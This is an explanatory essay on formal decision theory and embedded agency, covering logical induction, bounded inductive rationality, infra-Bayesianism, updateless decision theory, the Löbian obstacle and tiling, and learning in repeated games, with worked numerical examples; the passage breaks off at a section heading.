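### Logical uncertainty

An agent with limited time can be uncertain even when it has all the facts. Consider this sentence:

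7 + 4 + 9 + 3 + 8 + 5 + 1 + 6 + 7 + 2 + 9 is even.

Most people have to do some arithmetic before they know whether "17 + 19 + 25 = 63" is true. (The total is 61, so it is false.) Their uncertainty before they do the arithmetic is called logical uncertainty, because they can resolve it by working out what follows from things they already know, without observing anything new about the world.

In standard probability theory, whatever follows from an agent's knowledge must have probability 1, so the agent can't be uncertain about it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

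More computing power helps less than one might expect. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that no program can compute probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic in a way that respects everything one can prove. The best available procedure gives answers that eventually converge on such probabilities, but it never indicates how close they are.

### Logical induction

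Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and an agent that gives the sentence 75% will buy or sell shares at 75 cents. The agent updates its prices every day, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits these prices. Two of the terms need definitions:

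- A trader is a program that sees the prices up to day n and places orders. It is efficiently computable if working out the orders for day n takes no longer than some fixed power of n.
- A trader exploits the prices if the possible value of its holdings never falls below some fixed level but rises without limit. "Possible" here means consistent with what the slow process has proved so far.

Suppose the agent prices every sentence about a long sum, like the one above, at 50 cents until a proof arrives. A trader can add up the numbers, buy a share in a true sentence, wait for the proof and collect $1. If the trader holds only one share at a time, it never risks more than 50 cents, and its profit grows without limit. An agent that meets the criterion must therefore learn to price such sentences correctly before anyone proves them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*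 (2017) extends this argument to any pattern that an efficient program can find.

Orders must also change smoothly with prices. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would profit by buying it below 50 cents and by selling it at 50 cents or more. If their orders could switch abruptly at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Because the orders change smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price at which traders do neither.

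Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that meets the criterion. They prove that the probabilities of any agent meeting it converge and are consistent with one another in the limit. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the agent eventually gives each possible value from 0 to 9 a probability of about 10% for each late digit. It also learns what its own probabilities are and comes to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones.

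This supports a practical rule for questions you can't work out, which is to start from how often similar claims have turned out to be true and to change your odds if someone with a simple method could keep winning money by betting against you.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty, but the method's guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues, who developed it, call it "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. Mercier and colleagues defend the use of long-run results in statistics on the ground that scientists know roughly how fast those results become reliable. Logical induction has only weak guarantees about how fast its results become reliable, so it doesn't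 determine what odds to give on a particular conjecture today.

It also doesn't determine how to act. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, explain that choosing the action with the highest expected utility at the agent's prices fails because of the problem with counterfactuals. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent's prices imply that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. The agent then always takes the $5, so a bet on what the $10 would bring never pays out, and no trader can make money by correcting the mistake.

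### Testing promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by never asking what an untaken option would have paid. Their agent faces a choice in every round, estimates the reward it will get, picks an option, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. We can picture each hypothesis as an adviser who recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions:

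- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It gives every adviser a fair trial. It can go on rejecting an adviser who promises more than its own estimate only if it keeps testing the adviser, and the adviser's record keeps falling without limit. The record is the total reward in the tests minus the total promised.

Suppose one option pays 0.6 for certain, and the other pays the value of a very remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues have the agent face many such choices, with a different digit each time. Here is how three advisers might do if the digits are as unpredictable as coin tosses:

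| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward in tests | Record after 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.49 | 0.5 | about +0.5 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.9 | 0.5 | about −20 |

The agent can safely reject the adviser who promises 0.9, but it can't keep rejecting the one who promises a sure 0.6, because he always delivers that amount. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.6 in all but finitely many rounds. Since it may not overestimate, it must earn 0.6 on average, which it can do only by taking the sure reward nearly every time. If the sure reward were 0.4, the agent would have to bet on the digit nearly every time.

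The same reasoning handles a repeated five-and-ten problem. An adviser who says "take the $10 and you will get $10" always keeps that promise, so the agent must learn to take the $10, whether or not it could have found a spurious proof.

It also handles a choice on which standard theory contradicts itself. The first option pays 0.5 for certain, and the second pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the first option here, and nothing otherwise. An agent that could work out everything would know which option it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other one. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns that the second option pays nothing whenever it takes it, and settles on the first.

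A program can meet the two conditions by holding an auction among the advisers in every round. The highest bidder pays what he promised, the agent follows his recommendation, and he keeps the reward. Advisers who promise too much run out of money and can't bid. Every adviser receives a small allowance, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimate does too.

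As a rule for people, this means writing down the results a piece of advice is supposed to produce, trying it occasionally, and following it for as long as it produces them. The rule is easy to use and doesn't require a true model of the world. But it sets no deadline for choosing well, so an agent could choose badly for a million rounds and still meet both conditions. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about procedures that work only in the limit therefore fully applies to it.

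The agent also cares only about the current round. The security guard in the earlier example would learn that stealing $500 pays well tonight, even if she later loses her job for it. The theory doesn't determine what two such agents will do together either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate, but they can also settle on many other outcomes in which each gets more than the payoff of 1 it could guarantee itself.

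The need for tests is the most worrying part, for the same reason that random exploration is worrying. If an adviser promises the maximum reward for walking off a cliff, the agent has to keep testing that promise.

### Preparing for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced a more cautious approach, infra-Bayesianism, in the 2020 *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An ordinary hypothesis gives an exact probability to every observation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the world always stays within the set. "Every second digit repeats the one before it" is a complete hypothesis of this kind, although it does not constrain the other digits. An agent can therefore have a true hypothesis about a world too large for it to model.

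The agent values an action by the lowest expected reward it could have under any distribution in the set, and chooses the action for which this is highest:

value(a) = min over the distributions P allowed for a of E_P[reward]

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give an example with two slot machines. The first pays $1 with a chance between 30% and 70%, and the second with a chance between 40% and 80%. The chances may change every round, and an enemy may be setting them. The first machine guarantees an average of 30 cents per round and the second guarantees 40, so the agent plays the second.

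A Bayesian who thinks all values in each range are equally likely expects 50 cents from the first machine and 60 from the second, so she also chooses the second. Suppose the first machine's chance can instead be as high as 100%. The Bayesian now expects 65 cents from the first machine and switches to it. The infra-Bayesian agent stays with the second, because the first still guarantees only 30 cents.

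Gelb uses Omega to show when such caution helps. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks Bob one of them, and he can bet on the answer or refuse. He gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who expects to be right half the time, so he values a bet at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 5 cents. But Omega can predict both his answers and the correct ones, and asks him a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.10 = 47.5 cents per bet.

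An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assume that Omega chooses the question in any particular way. Her set includes the case in which Omega picks it to make her lose, so she refuses to bet and loses nothing. Bob could also refuse if he came to believe that his bets change the correct answers, but that belief would be false.

### Learning which limits hold

So far the agent has known its set of distributions in advance. Kosoy and Appel also want it to learn which of many sets is true. They measure its success by comparing it with someone who knows the true set from the start but not what the world will do within it. If V is the best average reward that such a person could guarantee, the agent's regret after T rounds is

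T × V − the agent's total expected reward

In the original slot machine example, V is 40 cents, so an agent that earns $380 in 1,000 rounds has a regret of $20. Comparing the agent with the best choice in hindsight would be more demanding, but Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this can be hopeless in worlds that react to the agent.

This measure also makes the agent less timid than it first appears. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If a machine always pays at least 60% of the time, "at least 40%" and "at least 60%" are both true of it. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis must earn about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

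In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved limits on regret for problems like the slot machines. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to many kinds of repeated decision. In two important cases, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. However, their method takes too much computation to be practical.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient method with this rate of learning, for a special case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. For example, a grocer might learn that apples and pears together sell in proportion to the space she gives them, although customers may split their purchases between the two in any way. In a simpler version of the method, the learner repeats one option many times and averages the results. If the average doesn't fit her current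 estimate of the equations, she revises the estimate and picks the option with the best guaranteed reward under the new one.

The simpler version's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is 0.01 per round over a million rounds, compared with 0.001 for the full method. But Kosoy and Pathak proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard. A fast method for any of them would give fast methods for many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Efficient learning of this kind may therefore be possible only in fairly simple settings.

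### The price of caution

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on two slot machines with a trap. One machine pays 1 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, each play of the better machine also has a chance of losing the player 1,000, which the results imply is about 1%. The infra-Bayesian agent treats safe and risky worlds as possibilities without assigning them probabilities, while the Bayesian agent assigns probabilities that may be wrong.

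| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution protected the agent from a disastrous prior, but the agent did no better than a Bayesian with a good one. In mostly safe worlds, it kept playing the worse machine and lost almost the whole difference in reward between the machines. Its regret still grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so it performed well below what Kosoy and Appel's theory guarantees.

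The agent did well at Newcomb's problem too. The clear box held $1 and the closed one held $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α dollars on average, and taking both is worth 11 − 10α. Taking only the closed box is therefore better when α is above 55%, and the agent chose accordingly. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because Aryal and colleagues had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

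For people, infra-Bayesianism supports comparing options by their worst outcomes within known limits, especially when an opponent may be choosing against them. This is good advice for a bettor facing Omega, but less useful to someone who can't say where the limits are. If both slot machines might pay anywhere from 0% to 100%, neither guarantees anything, so the rule doesn't favour either. A walker who counts every accident that could happen on a street may never leave the house. The theory doesn't determine which possibilities are too remote to include, and that choice can matter as much as a Bayesian's choice of prior.

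## Choosing policies and trusting later selves

People often make a plan and then learn something that makes them want to drop it. Usually they should, as when someone plans a picnic and wakes to heavy rain. But sometimes a person who drops every plan that stops suiting her ends up worse off than someone who keeps hers, because other people can predict what she will do.

### A card game

In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

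Bob does best by stating what he believes. If he thinks the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. Alice wants p to be as low as possible, whatever card she holds.

They play only once, and Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks, so if she is the kind of person who shows low cards, he will know that any card she hides is high.

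| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards, hide high ones | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always hide the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Showing low cards only some of the time doesn't help her. If she shows them with probability r, a hidden card is high with probability 1/(2 − r), and her average loss is 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars. She loses 33 cents on average if she shows half of them, and she loses least if she never shows them.

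So before the draw, Alice would like to commit to hiding the card. Once she has seen a low card, keeping that commitment costs her 25 cents, and she would have benefited from it only if she had drawn a high one.

A company spokesman faces the same problem. If he denies false rumours of a merger but says "no comment" about true ones, people soon learn that "no comment" means the rumour is true. To keep a real merger secret, he must also say "no comment" about false rumours, even when he would like to deny them.

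### Parfit's hitchhiker

Promises raise a similar difficulty, as an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he will. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing. A causal decision theorist would keep the money. So would an evidential one, since he already knows that he has been rescued. The driver can see this in advance, so she will probably leave either of them in the desert. The expected losses are:

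- If he would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- If he would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays gets his life in return, but in a case Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009, the person who pays gets nothing. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a perfect predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads.

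Before the toss, someone who would pay can expect 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and someone who wouldn't can expect nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, because you will never meet Omega again. The problem arises even if Omega is imperfect, since with these stakes, being someone who pays is better as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 55% of the time.

Demski and Garrabrant consider the card game equivalent to this problem. Drawing a low card corresponds to heads, because that is when Alice has to accept a loss for the sake of a better outcome in the case where she draws a high card.

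### Updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a theory that handles all three cases. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks readers to imagine being a program, S. It receives everything it remembers and perceives as an input X, and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places. For each possible Y, S considers how the world would run if S returned Y whenever it received X. It then returns the Y with the highest value of

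Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E is a complete history of the world, or a list of histories if S is unsure which program the world is. P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S responds to X with Y, and U(E) is its utility. The probabilities are those S had before it received X. S keeps every history in the sum, including those that X contradicts, which an ordinary Bayesian would first rule out.

In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100, and the stakes are $100 and $10,000. If its policy is to pay on heads, and the prediction is reliable, it ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. It pays, because refusing would leave it with $100 either way.

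Dai soon found a flaw in choosing one response at a time. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It is told which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is a chance r that it presses red on the other try, red is worth 5r and green is worth 10(1 − r). It therefore presses red whenever r is above 2/3, although green both times would be better. In 2010 Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses all its responses together:

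- Original version (UDT 1.0): for each observation o, choose the action a that maximises E[U | I respond to o with a].
- Revised version (UDT 1.1): choose the policy π that maximises E[U | my policy is π].

A policy here is a list of responses, one for each thing the agent might observe, and E[U] is expected utility under the agent's original beliefs.

Despite the name, an updateless agent can respond to evidence, because its policy can depend on what it observes. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn with five red and five white. Its best policy is to give red a probability equal to the share of red balls left, so after one red ball it gives red a probability of 4/9, the same answer as Bayes' rule. "Have a picnic unless it rains" is also a valid updateless policy.

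The theory departs from ordinary advice when your response in one situation affects what you get in another. Suppose Omega's coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely, and you see some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts only what you would do after these particular tosses, you should pay only if your estimate of the chance of heads is at most 10/11. After ten heads in a row, your estimate is 11/12, so you should refuse. But if Omega averages over what you would do after each possible sequence of practice tosses, you should pay even after ten heads, because refusing there would lower what you get on tails after every other sequence.

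For promises and secrets, the theory supports the advice most people already accept. The hitchhiker pays, and Alice hides her low card. The same reasoning supports threats. Demski and colleagues mention nuclear deterrence, where a country promises to retaliate even though doing so would leave it worse off and come too late to prevent the attack. An updateless agent would carry out such a threat if making it had seemed the best policy beforehand, so a guide to behaviour based on the theory would sometimes recommend revenge.

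### Accepting a known loss

Many philosophers think it can't be rational to hand over $10 for nothing. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses its bomb case to make the same objection with a life at stake. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as stuck, and suggests that paying comes from something outside decision theory, like "cooperating with your past self". On this view, you can agree that paying Omega does you no good and still pay, as you might keep a promise to someone who has died. This makes the advice easier to accept, but you still need a reason to cooperate with a past self who made a bet and lost.

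Whether you have a reason to pay may depend on what you care about. Demski and colleagues compare updateless choice to utilitarianism among your possible selves, since the self who sees heads gives up $10 so that the self who sees tails can have $100. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) points out that updateless decision theory assumes agents have no "indexical" values, such as caring especially about oneself, here and now. Humans seem to have such values, and someone who cares only about the self who actually exists has no obvious reason to pay.

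Defenders reply that the other theories undermine themselves. Before the toss, a causal theorist would sign a contract that forced her to pay on heads. Sylvester, commenting on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), objected that this doesn't make her inconsistent. She can be what philosophers call a "sophisticated" chooser, someone who predicts what she will later do and plans around it, like the professor who reasoned backwards through the dean's offers. She knows she won't pay and never plans to, so she never breaks a plan. Dai answered that she would still turn herself into someone who pays if she could, so she doesn't endorse her own way of choosing. When Soto described the best-known theories as unstable because they need commitments, Sylvester replied that this standard begs the question.

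Sylvester is right that wanting to bind oneself isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. A student who locks her phone in a drawer before an exam may be thinking clearly. But a person who can simply keep to a policy has an advantage when no drawer or contract is available, as in the desert.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Updateless choice also requires a lot from the earlier self. With two possible actions and 20 possible observations, there are 2²⁰ policies, more than a million. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* points out that the earlier self has to search through them, even though it is usually less capable than the later self. Demski and Garrabrant add that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, but real agents must be able to think of new possibilities.

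Yudkowsky objected to Soto's suggestion that updateless agents might be afraid to learn things. He argued that learning means reacting to new information as your past self would have wanted, so you never need to stay ignorant. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can let its actions depend on what it learns. But the agent must decide in advance which actions should depend on which information, and no rule for this works for every set of starting beliefs. If the beliefs were bad, the policy may be bad too. Agents with different starting beliefs may also adopt policies that clash, and some may race to commit first.

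One proposed repair is "open-minded updatelessness". When an agent thinks of a possibility it had missed, it asks what its earlier self would have chosen had it known. People usually treat promises this way. If you agree to meet a friend at a café and it burns down, you don't still go there, because you would have agreed to meet somewhere else had you considered a fire. But this requires guessing what an earlier self would have thought about something it never considered, and two people could honestly guess differently.

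### Uncertainty about mathematics

Dai's original statement left logical uncertainty open by assuming a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow gives the agent sensible beliefs about what follows from its choices. The agent needs such beliefs if Omega replaces the coin with a remote digit of π that nobody has calculated. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega gives you $100 as long as you would have paid had it been even. Before doing any calculation, you would value a policy of paying at $45. If you then calculate the digit and find that it is even, you learn that an odd digit was never possible, so it is much less clear that you should still honour your earlier judgement.

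If an agent should choose its policy using its earlier beliefs, it also needs to decide how much earlier. A logical inductor's first probabilities can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation, and Demski and colleagues see no value in following a policy based on them. They want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is an advantage, but they don't yet know how to achieve this. Soto and Demski worked out one updateless version of logical induction in 2023, which Demski and colleagues now describe as not very good.

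Another difficulty is defining what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. The observation could be the agent's complete set of beliefs, but a sentence listing all of them is far longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for beliefs about such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that these rules and a few others would be enough for a usable theory.

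One reader of Soto's post suggested avoiding the trouble by being updateless about observations but not about calculations, so that thinking clearly would never be a disadvantage. Such an agent would lose money when Omega uses digits of π, but the reader doubts that such cases are common. Soto replied that the distinction between observing and calculating is blurry, and that other agents might not agree to respect it. For a person deciding whether to keep a promise, the distinction seems good enough, because almost everything that tempts people to break promises is an observation, such as a better invitation.

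Dai has become much less confident in the theory. By 2023 he was "really not sure" that it was even on the right track, and he had mostly stopped working on decision theory. One of his reasons is that the theory assumes an agent can read its own code and work out how its choices are related to other agents' choices. People can't do this, and Dai doesn't know how they should estimate such connections instead.

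### The Löbian obstacle

So far the earlier self has decided how the later one should act. It could instead leave the decision to the later self and trust it to choose well. For example, someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans her route in advance but decides how to turn the steering wheel as she drives.

This kind of trust is harder to justify when the later self is more capable. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that improve themselves. If such an agent could predict its successor's actions in detail, it would already be as clever as the successor. It therefore has to rely on general facts about how the successor decides. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Standard expected utility theory can't model this kind of reasoning, because a perfect Bayesian who knows that her successor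 will choose the best action can work out which action that is.

Researchers therefore began with agents that act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a serious problem with these in 2013. Suppose Emmy, the robot, acts only when she has proved in some formal system T that the action is safe. She is thinking of building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same system. She will build it only if she can prove that everything it does will be safe.

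1. Emmy knows the successor's code, so she can prove that it will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. She can't check its proofs in advance, because it will find proofs that she can't. She needs a general principle, which is that any action T proves safe really is safe.
3. Emmy reasons only in T, so she has to prove this principle in T.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe", T also proves that the action is safe.
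5. If T proved the principle for every action, it would therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.
6. So if T is reliable, Emmy can't prove the principle, and she doesn't build the successor.

This is the Löbian obstacle. It is strange because the successor reasons exactly as Emmy does, and she relies on that reasoning whenever she acts. She has the same difficulty trusting her future self.

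Emmy could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, since a strong system can often prove a weaker one reliable. But that successor could approve only a successor with a still weaker system, so the systems would get weaker with each generation. Adding an axiom that T is reliable doesn't help either, because it creates a new, stronger system, and the axiom covers only the old one. An axiom that also covered the new system would make that system inconsistent.

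She could also trust her later selves without proof, but then she may put things off forever. Suppose her only task is to press a button at some point. Each day she reasons that tomorrow's Emmy will make sure the button gets pressed, so she doesn't need to press it today. Tomorrow's Emmy reasons the same way, so she never presses it. MIRI calls this the procrastination paradox.

### Ways around the obstacle

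One idea is to let Emmy act on a claim if she can prove that a proof of it exists, even when she can't prove the claim itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that accepts "S proves A", "S proves that S proves A" and so on as equally good reasons to act. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the machine may be able to prove that at least one of these statements holds without being able to prove any particular one, and then it still can't act.

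*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the assumptions instead. Löb's theorem requires an agent that believes everything it can prove, believes what follows from its beliefs, and believes that it has those beliefs. Most models of agents in game theory and philosophy use standard logics of knowledge and belief that make all three assumptions, and these logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the problem. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), Payor starts with a program that accepts provably safe successors but can't prove itself safe, then restores its trust in itself with a small change.

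Most people would say Emmy's mistake is to demand proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities, so an agent that only needs to be confident in its successor might escape the obstacle. Demski and colleagues have now worked out what such an agent needs. In their terms, an agent trusts a later self if it wouldn't alter that self when given the chance. A way of choosing "tiles" if agents that use it don't want to replace it, so it repeats over time like tiles across a floor. Causal decision theory doesn't tile, because an agent that uses it and expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather become one that takes one box.

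For the revised version of Dai's theory, the proof is almost trivial. The agent has already chosen its whole policy at once, and altering itself could only produce behaviour that some policy without alterations would also produce. But this agent leaves nothing for its later self to decide. The result for the original version is more interesting, because there the agent doesn't know what it will do later, only which rule it will use:

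1. Suppose the agent could alter itself now so that it would definitely do b in some later situation.
2. If only its behaviour matters, the alteration is worth exactly as much as leaving itself alone and doing b anyway.
3. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action now and an action later.
4. The agent expects its later self to choose the later half of that combination, with results at least as good.
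5. So the alteration is worth no more than the best thing it could do without one.

The fourth step depends on strong assumptions. The agent must not face a coordination problem like the one with the two buttons. It must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also allow each alteration to change only one response, so the theorem would not cover an AI system that rewrote much of its own code.

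*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about estimates. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, its preference for altering itself is also at most ε. For a boundedly rational inductive agent, which learns by testing promises, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero over many rounds. The proof needs further conditions, which differ between versions. One version assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. Another has the agent try every combination of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. Like the inductive agent's other guarantees, these results hold only on average over the long run.

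### Sticking to one's intentions

For Bratman, an intention is worth keeping partly because other people have made arrangements around it. Updateless choice adds a reason that can apply even before anyone has made arrangements. Others may be willing to rely on you only if you are someone who keeps to what you said. Updateless choice also suggests when to make exceptions. Before dropping a plan, you can ask whether you would have wanted to go through with it if you had known that your current situation might arise.

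Suppose a woman promises to help a friend move house, but on the day she would rather stay in bed. She should still go, because she could easily have foreseen this, and a promise that lapsed whenever she felt lazy would have been no use to her friend. If her child falls ill, she can stay at home, because she would have wanted that exception and her friend would have accepted it. If she privately plans to finish reading a novel and finds it dull, she can put it down, because nobody was relying on her to read it.

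The results on tiling suggest that binding yourself in advance is pointless if your later self will have the same aims and at least as good judgement, but can be worthwhile if you expect your aims to change or your choices to clash. For example, someone giving up smoking might throw away her cigarettes. This fits common sense, but the theorems are about idealised agents and nobody has tested them on people.

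Mixed populations also weaken the case for keeping promises. Dai worries about a population in which most agents are updateless, a few are causal theorists and nobody can tell them apart. Suppose 90% are updateless and cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They get 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, while the causal theorists, who defect, get 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 at the cooperators' expense. The cooperators are still right to cooperate by their own standard, since they would get only 1 each if they all defected.

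The hitchhiker's reason to pay likewise depends on how well the driver can predict whether he will. If she is right even 51% of the time, he does better as someone who pays, because his life is worth so much more to him than $1,000. If she can only guess, being someone who pays doesn't improve his chance of a lift, so any reason to pay her must come from somewhere else, such as gratitude or ethics.

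## Agents that predict one another

The driver in the desert has to predict what the hitchhiker will do, but the hitchhiker's choice doesn't depend on predicting the driver. In many games, each player has to predict someone who is also predicting them, and it may then be impossible for both predictions to be right.

Suppose Ann and Ben play rock-paper-scissors and both want to win. If Ann is certain that Ben will play rock, and she is right, she plays paper and wins. But if Ben had been certain that Ann would play paper, and he was right, he would have played scissors, so they can't both be certain and right about each other's move.

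Less confident predictions usually fail too. Suppose Ann believes that Ben plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, she expects an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 from paper, 0 from rock and −0.1 from scissors, so she always plays paper. If Ben predicts this, he always plays scissors, and Ann's belief about him is wrong.

The players avoid this only when each thinks the other is equally likely to make any of the three moves. All moves are then worth the same, so neither player has a reason to prefer one move or to randomise. If Ann settles ties by playing rock, Ben's belief about her is false.

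### The grain-of-truth problem

Suppose Ann tries to learn how Ben plays. She starts with a prior over his possible strategies, where a strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each move after any history of play. She updates the prior by Bayes' rule and plays her best response to what she then believes. Her prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to the strategy Ben uses. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies such that players who give each one positive probability, and play their best responses, are themselves using strategies from the set.

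*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One of them has no fixed round and never defects first. A player who believes the other is using one of these strategies should cooperate until a defection seems close enough and then defect forever, which is itself a strategy in the set. Two such players either cooperate forever or, from some round on, both defect forever.

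The set stops working if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected may now want to cooperate again, in case the other is playing tit for tat and will cooperate in return, but no strategy in the set defects first and later returns to cooperation.

Adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem. If Ben adds Ann's best response to the strategies he considers, his beliefs change, and so may his own best response. Ann then has to add Ben's new best response to the strategies she considers, which may change hers, and so on. AIXI has the same problem. It never considers a world that contains an AIXI, so two AIXIs playing each other would both lack a grain of truth.

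### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 what a grain of truth would achieve. They assumed the following:

- The same game repeats forever, and everyone sees every move after each round.
- Each player knows her own payoffs and gives later rounds less weight.
- Each player believes that the others choose independently of one another and of her own current move.
- Each player plays a best response to her beliefs.
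- Each player's prior has a grain of truth.

They proved that the players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. More exactly, for any ε > 0 there is a round after which, with probability above 1 − ε, play is within ε of an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

The proof has two steps. First, the players learn to predict each other. If Ann gives Ben's strategy a prior of 1/1,000, her log loss over the whole game is at most 10 bits more than that of someone who knew his strategy from the start. So her forecasts must eventually become accurate.

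Second, she may still be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise. For example, she may cooperate only because she believes Ben would answer one defection by defecting forever, when in fact he would forgive her. This doesn't affect the result, because play looks exactly the same as in a Nash equilibrium where Ben would defect forever.

The theorem is reassuring about Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. It also depends heavily on the last assumption. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that any Nash equilibrium trivially meets this assumption if each player considers only the strategy the other uses, but then the players have nothing to learn.

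### Why rich priors miss the truth

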